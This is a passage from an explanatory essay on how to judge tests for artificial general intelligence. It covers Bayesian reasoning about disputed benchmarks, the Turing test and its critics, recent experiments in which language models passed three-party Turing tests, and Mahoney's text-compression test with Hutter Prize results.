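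The overlap between reasoning and knowledge is harder to interpret. The researchers acknowledge that one general ability might drive scores on many benchmarks, and that their comparison doesn't correct for this. Freiesleben recommends starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, according to which different abilities rise and fall together because of a common factor, often called general intelligence. On that theory, the overlap might be expected, and might even be a good sign for AGI. So the same correlations can count against the benchmarks or in favour of the systems, depending on the theory used to interpret them.

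### The choice in numbers

Once people say how confident they were beforehand, probabilities can show how much to doubt the test and how much to doubt the judgment that the system is general. In an invented example, before anyone runs the test, the chance that it is valid is 0.70 and the chance that the system is general is 0.80. The two are independent, so learning whether one is true would not change the probability of the other. A valid test fails 2% of general systems and 95% of systems that are not general. An invalid test fails half of both kinds.

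The system fails. There are four possible situations, and multiplying the chance of each by the chance of a fail in it gives the last column:

| Test | System | Chance before | Chance of a fail | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | General | 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.0112 |
| Valid | Not general | 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.1330 |
| Invalid | General | 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.1200 |
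| Invalid | Not general | 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.0300 |
| Total | | 1.00 | | 0.2942 |

The two rows with a valid test add up to 0.1442, and dividing by the total gives a new probability of 0.49 that the test is valid. The two rows with a general system add up to 0.1312, which gives a probability of 0.45 that the system is general. The failure lowers both probabilities but doesn't settle whether to give up the test or the belief that the system is general.

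Now suppose the independent evidence is stronger, and the chance that the system is general starts at 0.99. The four products become 0.01386, 0.00665, 0.1485 and 0.0015, with a total of 0.17051. The chance that the test is valid drops to 0.12, while the chance that the system is general falls only to 0.95. The test and the result are the same as before, but the failure now counts almost entirely against the test. How strongly a failure counts against a test depends on how strong the independent evidence for the system is.

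When there is only weak evidence that the system is general, its failure is evidence that the test is valid. If the probability of generality starts at 0.30, a valid test would probably fail the system, so a failure raises the probability of validity from 0.70 to 0.76 and lowers that of generality to 0.08. In this example, each failure supports the test's validity if the probability of generality starts below about 0.48.

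A second system's failure can raise the chance that the first system is general, because it makes it more likely that the test is at fault. Suppose the evidence for the first system is again 0.80, and a second system with equally good but separate evidence also fails. Validity falls further, to 0.28, but the chance that the first system is general goes back up from 0.45 to 0.60. This assumes that the two systems are unrelated. If they share a design and training data, they may also share a real weakness, and the second failure is then much weaker evidence against the test.

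The results also depend on how an invalid test goes wrong. If it is too hard and fails 90% of all systems, then in the original example the probability that the test is valid drops to 0.35, while the probability that the system is general drops only to 0.55. A critic therefore has a stronger case against a test if they can identify its flaw than if they only suspect it has one.

### When a system passes and people call the test too easy

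The opposite dispute arises when a machine passes a test and people who had accepted the test decide that it never required intelligence. This habit is known as the "AI effect", and its critics call it moving the goalposts. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the joke that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet.

In the same book, Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) points out that successful chess programs search a tree of moves and countermoves, which is a much narrower task. People then had good reason to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence, since Deep Blue could do nothing else. The chess test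 would have wrongly admitted Deep Blue, and anyone who counts false rejections against a test has to count this kind of error too.

Wang defends the AI effect more broadly. He notes that computers have long solved many problems far better than people, yet most people still don't regard that as intelligence. He thinks their intuition is right, because he distinguishes skill from intelligence.

People who complain about moving goalposts also have a serious point. If a test is judged too easy as soon as a machine passes it, no machine can succeed, and no evidence can count against the belief that machines aren't intelligent. Each revision is also a failed prediction about which tasks need general intelligence. Someone who was wrong about chess and then about several other tasks has a poor record, which is a reason to distrust their next proposal.

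Suppose a sceptic gives a system a 0.05 chance of being general and, as before, gives the test a 0.70 chance of being valid. A valid test passes 98% of general systems and 5% of others, and an invalid one passes half of each. If the system passes, the chance that the test is valid falls to 0.31, so the sceptic is right to lose confidence in it. But the chance that the system is general rises to 0.19, almost four times what it was. A sceptic who abandons the test and still gives the system a 0.05 chance of being general has ignored part of the evidence.

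The sceptic can honestly stay at 0.05 only by finding that the test is invalid for a reason that doesn't depend on the result. If the answers were in the system's training data, for example, a pass may show nothing, and the sceptic can go back to the original estimate. Leaked answers are a fault whether the system passes or fails, but "a machine did it, so it can't have been hard" is an objection only if the system passes.

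Roitblat calls it a fallacy to infer a system's method from its success, because the system may have used a method that works only on the test. The inference is a fallacy if a pass is supposed to be proof, but a pass can still be good evidence. The objection also applies equally to every test, so by itself it can't justify replacing one test with another. It becomes useful when the critic names a further test that would tell the methods apart.

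One of his own examples suggests how. Two opposite corners are removed from a chequered board of 64 squares, and the problem is whether 31 dominoes can cover the rest. A computer could try every arrangement. It could instead prove that covering the board is impossible, since each domino covers one dark and one light square and the two missing squares are the same colour. Both methods give the right answer on this board. On a much larger one, trying every arrangement soon becomes hopeless, while the argument about colours works immediately. A critic who says in advance that a system must also solve the larger board has changed the test once, for a stated reason, and has said what the test will be from then on.

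If someone announces a limit beforehand, others can tell later whether they have evaded it. Wang has in effect announced one by saying that a system whose ability keeps growing with experience would count. If such a system appeared and he then asked for something else, anybody could point to the change. Each new version of Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles should likewise be compared with what its makers said before systems did well on the old one.

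Developers who blame a test after their own system fails should meet these standards too. OpenAI had independent reasons for rejecting many SWE-bench problems, which anyone can check by comparing the problem descriptions with the hidden tests. But a developer who audits only failures, as OpenAI did, can make a test look harsher than it is, even if every fault it reports is real. Developers could avoid this by auditing a random sample of passes and failures, chosen before they see the scores.

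## The Turing test: sufficient, necessary or only evidence

Conversation is the oldest of the five kinds of criterion. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing argued that using the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" to answer whether machines can think would amount to taking an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. He instead asked whether a machine could do well at a game.

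### The imitation game

In Turing's original game, an interrogator in a separate room questions a man and a woman, known only as X and Y, and reads their typed answers. The interrogator has to say which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In what people now call the Turing test, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a human being.

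Typing hides voices and appearances, which Turing considered irrelevant. The questions can be about almost anything. His examples include requests for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the sum of two large numbers and a chess move.

The game bears on *general* intelligence because the interrogator can ask about anything. In 1964 the philosopher Keith Gunderson objected that winning the game shows only one ability. He compared Turing to a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" when all it does is suck up dust. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Graham Oppy and David Dowe reply that a conversation can call on memory, arithmetic, the rules of games and some knowledge of politics, so nothing could be very good at the game and bad at everything else. But their reply depends on the interrogator, because a machine that can't do arithmetic or play chess can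 still win if nobody asks about either.

### What Turing claimed for the test

Turing admitted that the game might be "weighted too heavily against the machine". If a man had to pass himself off as a machine, his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away immediately, even though he can think. Likewise, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but lose because it is very different from what people do. Turing called this a very strong objection, but replied that it need not trouble us if somebody builds a machine that plays the game well.

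This reply answers the objection only if passing is meant as a sufficient condition, and only once some machine has passed. In her entry on the test in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot therefore takes Turing to mean that passing is sufficient for thinking but not necessary, and so not a definition of it. Turing said in a 1952 BBC discussion that he did not want to define thinking. So David Clark's 2007 complaint about the Turing test repeated an objection that Turing had accepted in 1950.

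Darren Abramson (2011), in *Descartes' influence on Turing*, agrees that Turing did not consider passing the test necessary for intelligence. But he argues that Turing did hold another condition to be necessary, which is that a computer's behaviour must be unpredictable even to someone who has its program. Abramson calls this the epistemic-limitation condition. He finds it mainly in Turing's replies to Lady Lovelace's objection that a machine can only do what its programmer intended. In 1951, for example, Turing wrote that arranging a learning machine's experiences so that it grew into a form the teacher had planned would be a "gross form of cheating", almost like hiding a man inside it.

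Not knowing how a program works isn't enough reason to credit the computer with what it produces. Abramson imagines a composer who writes a program that produces symphonies she composed years ago, and who dies without telling anyone how it works. The next symphony is then unpredictable, but nobody who knew the facts would say that the computer had composed it. Abramson thinks Turing had in mind programs whose behaviour surprises even people who can read them. Turing's 1936 work implied that such programs exist.

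If passing the test is sufficient for intelligence, then anything that passes must also meet every necessary condition. According to Abramson, Turing believed that, in practice, any machine that could pass would also be unpredictable in the required way. On this reading, a pass is a sign of something inside the machine, and Turing would be wrong about the connection if a machine passed even though its builder could foresee every reply.

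In the same 1952 discussion, Turing remarked that as soon as people can see cause and effect at work in a brain, they stop regarding it as thinking and call it "unimaginative donkey-work". This is the AI effect applied to brains. If intelligence depended on people not understanding how a system works, progress in neuroscience could make all of us unintelligent. Abramson's version of the condition avoids this problem, since reading the program doesn't make it predictable. But many short programs are unpredictable in that sense and do nothing clever, so meeting the condition is very weak evidence of intelligence.

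### Machines that could think and still fail

In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The player waits about 30 seconds and answers 105621, but the correct answer is 105721. A computer that gave the right answer in a thousandth of a second would lose the game, so a machine also needs the skill to hide how good it is at arithmetic, by pausing and sometimes making the kind of mistake a person would make.

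Oppy and Dowe add the case of a machine that refuses to lie on moral grounds, which would fail the test if the interrogator asked whether it was a machine. Chuck Esterbrook's "baby AGI" would fail because its language is primitive.

The cognitive scientist Robert French made the best-known argument of this kind in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990). He imagined an island where the only things that fly are seagulls. Two philosophers there devise a test for flight, which something passes if they can't tell it from a seagull on radar. Anything that passes can fly, but aeroplanes, helicopters and bats fail. French thought the Turing test had the same fault, because it would detect only intelligence that had grown up in a human culture.

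French also described questions that would expose a machine. People recognise a word faster if they have just seen a related one, so an interrogator could ask whether strings of letters are words and time the answers. The interrogator could also ask for ratings of "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, "Flugly" as a name for a teddy bear, or a pen as a weapon compared with a grand piano as a wheelbarrow. French expected English speakers from similar cultures to largely agree, because they rely on thousands of associations that they learned by living a human life and could not list. He concluded that the interrogator could identify a machine that had not lived such a life.

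Oppy and Dowe doubt that the questions are reliable. Turing's arrangement can hide response times, as it already hides voices. One of the two thinks "Flugly" would be a terrible name for a teddy bear, because at his college "fugly" was an insult. They also ask why a machine that learns could not pick up the same associations a child does. Language models make this objection stronger, since they learn from enormous amounts of text written by people who have those associations.

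French's seagull example shows that an intelligent machine could fail the test, which Turing had conceded. His ratings questions support a prediction that no machine without a human life will ever pass. If the prediction were right, a pass would still be sufficient for intelligence, just as jumping to the Moon is sufficient for being a good athlete, but nobody would learn anything from the condition because nothing would meet it.

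### A machine that looks up every reply

The best-known objection to sufficiency comes from the philosopher Ned Block, whose *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that stores sensible replies for every possible conversation up to a fixed length, such as an hour. Each time a message arrives, the machine looks up the whole conversation so far and sends the stored reply. It would pass any test within that length, but Block argued that it would have only the intelligence of a toaster.

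The table would be very large. Suppose the interrogator can choose from only a million messages at each turn. After one turn there are 10⁶ possible conversations, after two there are 10¹², and after ten there are 10⁶⁰, each needing its own stored reply. The observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so by fourteen turns the table would need more entries than there are atoms. Oppy and Dowe cite a more careful calculation by Drew McDermott, in which a table for 50 exchanges would have about 10²²²⁷⁸ entries.

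Block's machine is impossible to build, but that does not save the claim that passing *logically* guarantees intelligence, because one conceivable exception would refute it. Oppy and Dowe note that a defender could still insist that the table machine is intelligent, since it does process information. Stuart Shieber, in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), accepts the exception. He compares the table to the teleprinter in Turing's game because it relays Aunt Bertha's intelligence. But he argues that a very slightly weaker claim survives.

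His argument borrows from the theory of interactive proofs, which let someone check a claim by asking random questions when checking it directly is impractical. A woman who says she can tell two brands of cola apart can prove it by tasting unlabelled cups in a random order. If she is only guessing, she has a 1 in 2 chance of being right about one cup and about a 1 in a million chance of being right about all twenty. The proof is never certain, but more cups can make the doubt as small as anyone likes.

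Shieber applies this to conversation. Suppose a machine can reply sensibly in at most half of all possible conversations, and interrogators choose *k* of them at random. The chance that it replies sensibly in more than three quarters of those is less than e^(−*k*/16). This limit is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. So a machine that keeps passing almost certainly has a general ability to converse, including in conversations nobody tried.

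He then asks how much a machine would need to store to get that ability from a table. English carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of likely texts. (Matt Mahoney's case for a compression test also starts from the link between conversation and predictable text.) Shieber estimates the universe's maximum storage by assuming one bit in every cube with sides of 10⁻³⁵ metres, the smallest size that physicists think can hold information. That allows 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic metre. The part of the universe that could ever have affected us is smaller than 10⁷⁹ cubic metres, so it could hold at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. The number of likely texts reaches 10²⁰⁰ at about 670 characters, or 140 words.

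A table the size of the universe could therefore not handle interrogators who say more than 140 words. Saying that many words aloud takes less than a minute, though typing them at 40 words a minute takes about three and a half. The limit hardly depends on the physical estimate of how much information the universe can hold, since even a capacity of 10¹²⁰⁰ bits would raise it only to about 800 words.

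For a real machine the limit is far lower. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models in the experiments below, has 405 billion adjustable numbers. If each takes 16 bits, the model holds about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, and the number of likely texts exceeds that at about 43 characters. A machine that size could not have memorised replies to everything an interrogator might say in a single sentence, so language models are not Block's table.

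Shieber acknowledges that, although he has answered Block, some other argument against sufficiency might succeed. His calculation also assumes that the interrogators choose from *all* possible conversations. If they stay with a few familiar subjects, a much smaller store of prepared material might be enough to pass. He describes the "cooked demo", in which the interrogator keeps to topics that the program handles well. A reader of the transcript can't tell that the topics were restricted, because the answers look just as good.

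John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, is an objection of another kind. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People pass in notes in Chinese, he follows the rules to write replies, and Chinese speakers outside find the replies fluent. He understands none of it, and Searle concludes that no program can produce understanding just by manipulating symbols. His critics answer that the whole room might understand Chinese even if the man doesn't. Searle can grant that a machine does everything a person does, so no test of performance could answer his objection. That makes his argument less relevant to AGI in the sense of broad competence, which Mark Gubrud said did not require consciousness.

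### Four readings of a pass

Oppy and Dowe distinguish four claims people have made for the Turing test. The strongest is that passing is both necessary and sufficient for intelligence. They find hardly anyone who has said this explicitly, but complaints that the test is unfair to unusual minds make sense only if passing is supposed to be necessary.

The second claim is that passing is logically sufficient for intelligence, so nothing unintelligent could conceivably pass. People who believe this usually have a hard test in mind, perhaps one in which a machine behaves like a person for a whole lifetime. Block's table is meant as a counterexample to this claim.

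On the criterial reading, passing the test establishes intelligence only together with other facts about the machine and the world, which might include the physical impossibility of Block's table. New facts can overturn the verdict. The philosopher James Moor gave the example of a machine that passes, after which we learn that a person was operating it by remote control.

The remaining claim is that a pass makes intelligence more probable. Oppy and Dowe think this is what Turing meant, since his forecast used percentages. The size of the increase depends on the length of the conversations, the number of games, and the skill of the interrogators and of the people who play against the machine.

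### The experiments of Jones and Bergen

Cameron Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, tested several programs in experiments first made public in 2025. Each interrogator chatted by text with a person and a program at the same time, on a split screen, knowing that one was a machine. After five minutes, the interrogator had to choose which was human, say how confident they were and give reasons. The participants were 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited online. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned people to ask or answer questions.

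The researchers used two prompts for the language models. In the basic prompt, they told the model only that it was taking part in a Turing test. In the persona prompt, they also told it to behave like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

Eric Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, also reports a second experiment, with 205 new participants and conversations of 15 minutes. The figures show how often the interrogator chose the program as the human:

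| System | Prompt | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | Persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Basic | 38% | not reported |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | None | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 21% | not tested |

Jones and Bergen count 50% as a pass, because interrogators who can't tell the machine from the human will be right half the time. Turing never set a pass mark, but many people have taken one from his forecast that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes, which means the machine wins at least 30% of the time. By that standard, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa pass even with the basic prompt, but ELIZA is only seven points short, which is too close for a 30% mark to mean much. In 2014 supporters of a chatbot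 called Eugene Goostman claimed a pass because it had fooled 33% of its judges. The trial was small, and Oppy and Dowe don't accept it as evidence of what an average interrogator would do.

GPT-4.5's 73% is also odd, because it would have scored about 50% if the interrogators had seen no difference between it and the people it played against. They did see differences but usually misread them, so reversing all their verdicts would have given the right answer 73% of the time. GPT-4.5 was therefore distinguishable from the people it played against, but it fitted the interrogators' idea of a human being better than those people did.

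The interrogators' reasons help explain this. According to Dolan, most of them made small talk about daily life, opinions and feelings, and they tended to choose a player who made small spelling mistakes, lacked some piece of knowledge or wrote informally. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says he thinks Turing imagined mathematical and logical ability rather than these traits, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

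The results count against French's prediction, since three models reached 50% although none has lived a human life. He could fairly reply that he did not propose small talk, and that interrogators who asked for ratings of invented cereal names might do better. The students did slightly better than the online participants, perhaps because they could ask each other about their campus. Shared local knowledge exposed some machines, as French would expect, but not enough to bear out his prediction. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) has since reported that a language model passed the test in Finland. It treats success in one culture as a reason to ask which signs of humanity the judges relied on and whether the same model would pass elsewhere.

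### What the results show under each reading

In the experiments, GPT-4.5 passed with one prompt and failed with the other, which is a problem for anyone who holds that passing is both necessary and sufficient for intelligence. On that view, the pass shows that GPT-4.5 is intelligent, because passing is sufficient, and the failure shows that it isn't, because passing is necessary. The four-step argument against a test normally needs outside evidence that the rejected system is intelligent, but here the test itself provides it.

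A defender of the test can reply that the model with the persona prompt and the model with the basic prompt are two different systems, as a model with and without its harness can be. But then an intelligent system could differ from an unintelligent one only in having a prompt that describes a shy young person who uses slang. It would be more sensible to count a model as passing if *some* prompt enables it to pass. This is close to Turing's wording, since he asked whether a computer could play the game well with a suitable program. It also means that we can infer very little from GPT-4o's 21% about what it could do with better instructions.

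If passing the Turing test is logically sufficient for intelligence, and a short chat with volunteers counts as the test, then GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B are intelligent. Yet hardly anyone describes LLaMa-3.1-405B, a model from 2024, as an AGI. Defenders of this reading would probably reply, with good reason, that five or 15 minutes is not enough, since they always meant a harder test. But they should then say how long and hard the test has to be, because otherwise they could dismiss any pass as too easy.

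On the criterial reading, how much a pass shows depends on what else is known about the systems that passed. Block's objection no longer counts against them, since they are much too small to be lookup tables, but other facts do. People wrote the persona, and without it the models lost most of their games. Bergen thinks the models can appear human but may not be able to work out for themselves how to do so. This is less damaging than Moor's man at the remote control, because the model still wrote every reply. The interrogators also mostly made small talk. Oppy and Dowe answered Gunderson that a good interrogator's questions would cover many abilities, but these interrogators' questions usually didn't. A pass here is therefore good evidence of skill at casual conversation and much weaker evidence of general competence.

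On the probabilistic reading, the strength of a pass as evidence depends on how often a system that is *not* general would pass. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one system in five is general and that a general system has a 90% chance of passing. Before language models existed, it seemed almost impossible for any other system to pass. If the chance was 1%, a pass would have been 90 times as likely from a general system and would have raised the probability of generality from 20% to 96%. Now suppose that a fluent chatbot with the right persona has a 60% chance of passing, whether or not it can do much else. A pass is then only 1.5 times as likely from a general system and raises the probability from 20% to 27%.

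Some critics are moving the goalposts by giving a pass less weight now that machines have managed it. But Gunderson's doubts date from 1964 and Block's from 1981, long before any of these systems existed. There is also a reason to discount the pass whether or not GPT-4.5 is general. The persona prompt raised its score from 36% to 73% without giving it new abilities in arithmetic, planning or anything else outside the conversation, so the score depends heavily on something other than general competence.

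More demanding interrogators could restore some of the test's value. The 15-minute games were a step in that direction, and the models still passed. But the interrogators were again members of the public. Dolan suggests that future research might compare them with computer scientists, but no test with expert or hostile interrogators seems to have followed. Far fewer systems without general competence could pass many long games against people who knew their usual weaknesses and asked about chess, arithmetic and unfamiliar problems as well as making small talk, so a pass would again be strong evidence.

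## Compression and universal intelligence as criteria

The result of a Turing test depends on who asks the questions. Mahoney's *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999) proposed a test that needs no judges. A program compresses a standard file of English text so that it can later restore every character, and the smaller the compressed file, the better the score. Any link between file size and intelligence depends on how compression works.

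### Why better prediction makes files shorter

Suppose a text contains the words "Roses are" 1,000 times, always followed by one of four words. The next word is "red" half of the time, "white" a quarter of the time, and "pink" and "thorny" an eighth of the time each. A program that gives all four words codes of the same length needs two bits (binary digits) for each word, using 00, 01, 10 and 11. It can save space by giving the more frequent words shorter codes, such as 0 for "red", 10 for "white", 110 for "pink" and 111 for "thorny". The average is then ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits per word, which saves 250 bits over the 1,000 occurrences.

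In general, something with probability *p* should get a code of about −log₂ *p* bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of ½ and 3 bits for ⅛. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved that no code has a shorter average length if the probabilities are right.

Wrong probabilities make the file longer. If a program assigns probability 1/2 to "thorny", 1/4 to "pink" and 1/8 each to "red" and "white", it will use 1 bit for "thorny", 2 for "pink" and 3 each for "red" and "white". On the same text it needs 2.625 bits per word on average, more than the 2 bits it would need if it treated all four words as equally likely. This average is the *cross-entropy*, H_Q(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ Q(x), where P(x) is how often x occurs and Q(x) is the probability the program assigns to it. It is lowest when Q equals P.

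Real compressors do this for each character in turn, using arithmetic coding, which also handles probabilities like 0.3 and wastes less than one bit on the entire file. The decompressor can read the code because it makes the same predictions from the text it has restored so far.

### From compression to the imitation game

Mahoney argued that ideal text compression is harder than winning Turing's game. He used three probability distributions over answers to the judge's questions: L for the human's answers, M for the machine's, and J for the answers the judge expects from a human. If M = L, nobody can tell the two players apart by their answers. But in Mahoney's account, the machine wins even if M differs from L, as long as H_J(M) < H_J(L), meaning its answers surprise the judge less, on average, than the human's do.

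Suppose the judge asks the players to complete "Roses are" and knows exactly how often people give each answer, so that J = L. The human's answers then surprise the judge by 1.75 bits on average. A machine that always answers "red" surprises the judge by only 1 bit, so it wins without M = L, even though it gives just one of the four answers. The best compression requires M = L, and this machine would be useless as a compressor because it gives the other three answers a probability of zero and has no code for them.

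GPT-4.5 may have won in this way when interrogators preferred it to real people. Mahoney's condition assumes that judges go by average surprise, but a judge who asked about roses twenty times and heard "red" every time would become suspicious.

Mahoney (2006), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, explains how an ideal compressor could play the imitation game. It can calculate the probability of any text, so it can calculate the probability of an answer *a* to a question *q* as P(a|q) = P(qa)/P(q), where *qa* is the question followed by the answer. It then picks its answers with those probabilities. If they match the probabilities with which people answer, the machine will give each answer as often as people do.

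If this is right, ideal compression is sufficient for passing the Turing test, and so is as good a sign of general intelligence as a pass. It isn't necessary for passing, since the machine that always says "red" can win without it. The argument also doesn't establish how close to the ideal a real compressor has to come. Answers that require several steps of reasoning make up a small part of ordinary text, so a program could predict all of them badly and still predict text well on average.

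Mahoney looked for evidence that better compression correlates with knowledge of language. In 1999 he ran seven compressors on *Alice in Wonderland* and *Far from the Madding Crowd*, after reducing both books to 26 letters and the space. The best program needed 1.86 bits per character for the first and 1.94 for the second. Experiments in which people predicted text had shown that English of this kind contains at most 1.3 bits per character. He then swapped pairs of letters, words or phrases and compressed the books again. Scrambling the text worsened the results of the better compressors more, which suggests that they had relied more on grammar and meaning. Cronbach and Meehl recommended this kind of check for psychological tests, though seven programs are a small sample.

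### The test of 2007

In April 2007, on the AGI mailing list, Mahoney described the AGI he had in mind and set pass marks for his test. The AGI would replace a personal computer's operating system and do whatever a human assistant could do, at least as quickly and accurately. It might write and submit a research paper, find consulting work, or look at five sides of a scrambled Rubik's cube and display the sixth.

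For text, the machine has to compress 1 GB losslessly to about 1 bit per character. The decompressor counts towards the compressed size, and the machine must not have any prior training. Mahoney took 1 GB to be the amount of language a person encounters between infancy and adulthood, and 1 bit per character to be about how well people predict text. He limited the amount of text so that a program could not make up for slow learning with more data.

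The video part allows some loss. The machine must compress 275 TB of DVD-quality video, about 20 years of viewing at 16 hours a day, to 800 MB. An audience watches a two-hour film and, a day later, watches either the same film or the decompressed version. The machine passes if the audience can tell which version it saw no more than 75% of the time. The decompressor may take up to 20 years.

Mahoney derived the 800 MB from a rate of 10 bits per second, but that total is correct only for 24 hours of viewing a day. At his stated 16 hours, it is about 530 MB. The rate itself is a bigger problem. He called it a rough guess, and one estimate of long-term memory that he cited works out at only half a bit per second. At 10 bits per second, a two-hour film has to fit into 9,000 bytes, about three pages of plain text. Nobody could recreate a film convincingly from that. A machine might follow every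 film it saw, discuss it as well as a critic and still fail because it couldn't generate images. Mahoney wanted an AGI to have this ability even though people don't. That is reasonable to want from a computer, but it doesn't show that general intelligence requires it.

### Exact wording

Mark Waser objected to the text part, arguing that words can express the same knowledge in a near-infinite number of ways, while a lossless compressor has to restore the exact words. He thought this requirement made the problem far harder than intelligence alone, and saw no benefit in adding it.

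Mahoney had already estimated in 2006 how many bits it takes to specify a sentence's exact wording. If there are 1,000 ways to write a sentence, specifying one takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. A sentence of 100 characters takes about 100 bits at the pass mark, so the exact wording accounts for a tenth of that. He now told Waser that the requirement was fair because every compressor needs the same extra bits. Waser replied that fairness was irrelevant. He was right, because extra bits that every compressor needs don't affect a ranking but can make them all miss a fixed pass mark.

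Mahoney could have given a better answer. The people in Shannon's experiments also had to guess the exact letters, so an estimate of 1 bit per character already includes the bits needed to specify the wording. A machine with a human feel for likely phrases is therefore at no disadvantage. But the choice of wording adds only 10 bits if the machine can work out the 1,000 sentences and give each a sensible probability. A machine that reasons in some other form and writes stiff, foreign-sounding English might know exactly what an article means and still fail the test because it is bad at guessing the next word. Waser's objection therefore succeeds against the claim that passing is necessary, but it does not show that a machine could pass without understanding anything.

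David Clark asked whether people with unlimited storage, who would never need to compress anything, would stop being intelligent. They wouldn't, and they could still predict, which is the ability Mahoney's test depends on, so they aren't a counterexample to it.

### Programs that pass the text test

One bit per character on 1 GB comes to 125 MB. The usual file for such contests is enwik9, the first billion bytes of a copy of English Wikipedia from March 2006. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter offers prizes for compressing it, and according to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, the record in April 2026 was 110,793,128 bytes. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set it in September 2024 with the program fx2-cmix. A new winning entry must be at least 1% smaller. The rules allow each program 10 GB of memory, 100 GB of disk space and no graphics processors. The time limit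 depends on the computer's speed and is about 49 hours on one core of the organisers' laptop.

Another compressor, phda9, had already compressed the file to under 125 MB by July 2019. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs on the same file without the prize's hardware limits, and the totals there are lower still. Tom's Hardware's *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* reports two of the newer results, for cmix-neif 2.0 and tufazip. The table compares them with gzip, a common compressor, and with two estimates of how well people predict English.

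| Program or estimate | Total size | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 322.6 MB | 2.58 |
| Mahoney's pass mark | 125.0 MB | 1.00 |
| phda9 (2019) | 116.7 MB | 0.93 |
| fx2-cmix (2024) | 110.8 MB | 0.89 |
| tufazip (2026) | 105.4 MB | 0.84 |
| cmix-neif 2.0 (2026) | 89.35 MB | 0.71 |
| Shannon's lower estimate for people | 75.0 MB | 0.60 |

Hardly anyone would call phda9 an AGI. The prize's rules allow a program to fail on every input except enwik9, so a winning entry may be unable to accept a question. By Mahoney's own description of an AGI, the text test has passed programs that aren't AGIs, so passing it isn't sufficient. His full 2007 test avoids this problem because it also has a video part, which a text compressor can't pass.

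enwik9 isn't all prose, so a defender might say that it is too easy. The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* puts the share of clean text at about 75%, and the rest is tables, links and markup, much of it repetitive. At 1 bit per character, the 750 MB of prose would take up 93.75 MB, leaving fx2-cmix about 17 MB for the other 250 MB, or 0.55 bits per character. If fx2-cmix used less than that on the markup, it needed more than 1 bit per character for the prose. This defence doesn't work for cmix-neif 2.0, which used at most about 0.95 bits per character on the prose, even if the markup took no space. That margin is thin, and the 75% share is approximate.

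The pass mark itself is more doubtful. Shannon could only estimate that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per character, for text without punctuation or capital letters, and Mahoney chose a value near the middle. In 2006 Mahoney conceded that nobody had measured how well people predict this particular file. The Hutter Prize uses the low end of Shannon's range, which suggests that people might compress enwik9 to 75 MB. No program in the table has reached that size. Shannon's range is decades older than the contest, so the target wasn't made harder in response to the programs' progress. But the fall from 116.7 MB to 89.35 MB gives no reason to think that saving another 14 MB will turn a compressor into an assistant.

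Some of the progress comes from exploiting features of Wikipedia rather than of English. The documentation for *fx2-cmix* lists language processing among the program's main changes, but also a transformation for Wikipedia's format and a new order for the articles. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, asks whether such programs learn syntax, meaning "or just formatting", and thinks recent entries probably fit enwik9 too closely. The Hutter Prize's organizers expect the major gains to come from programs that learn their rules from the data, and such programs should do well on other texts too.

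Running the programs on text they were not built for would settle this. Some newer contests do something similar. The *Generic Compression Benchmark* creates its data by running randomly generated programs, so entrants have no fixed file to study, and *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge* (2026) stresses the importance of hidden test data.

### Systems that the size rule shuts out

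The text test can also produce the opposite error. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models from the Turing test experiments, takes up about 810 GB, which is 810 times the size of uncompressed enwik9. Because the decompressor counts towards the total, the model would fail even if it predicted every character perfectly. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* remarks that under these rules a model like GPT-5 ends up "stupider than a cat". It calculates that if an extra terabyte of model saves 0.01 bits per byte, the savings offset the added size only after about 800 TB of text.

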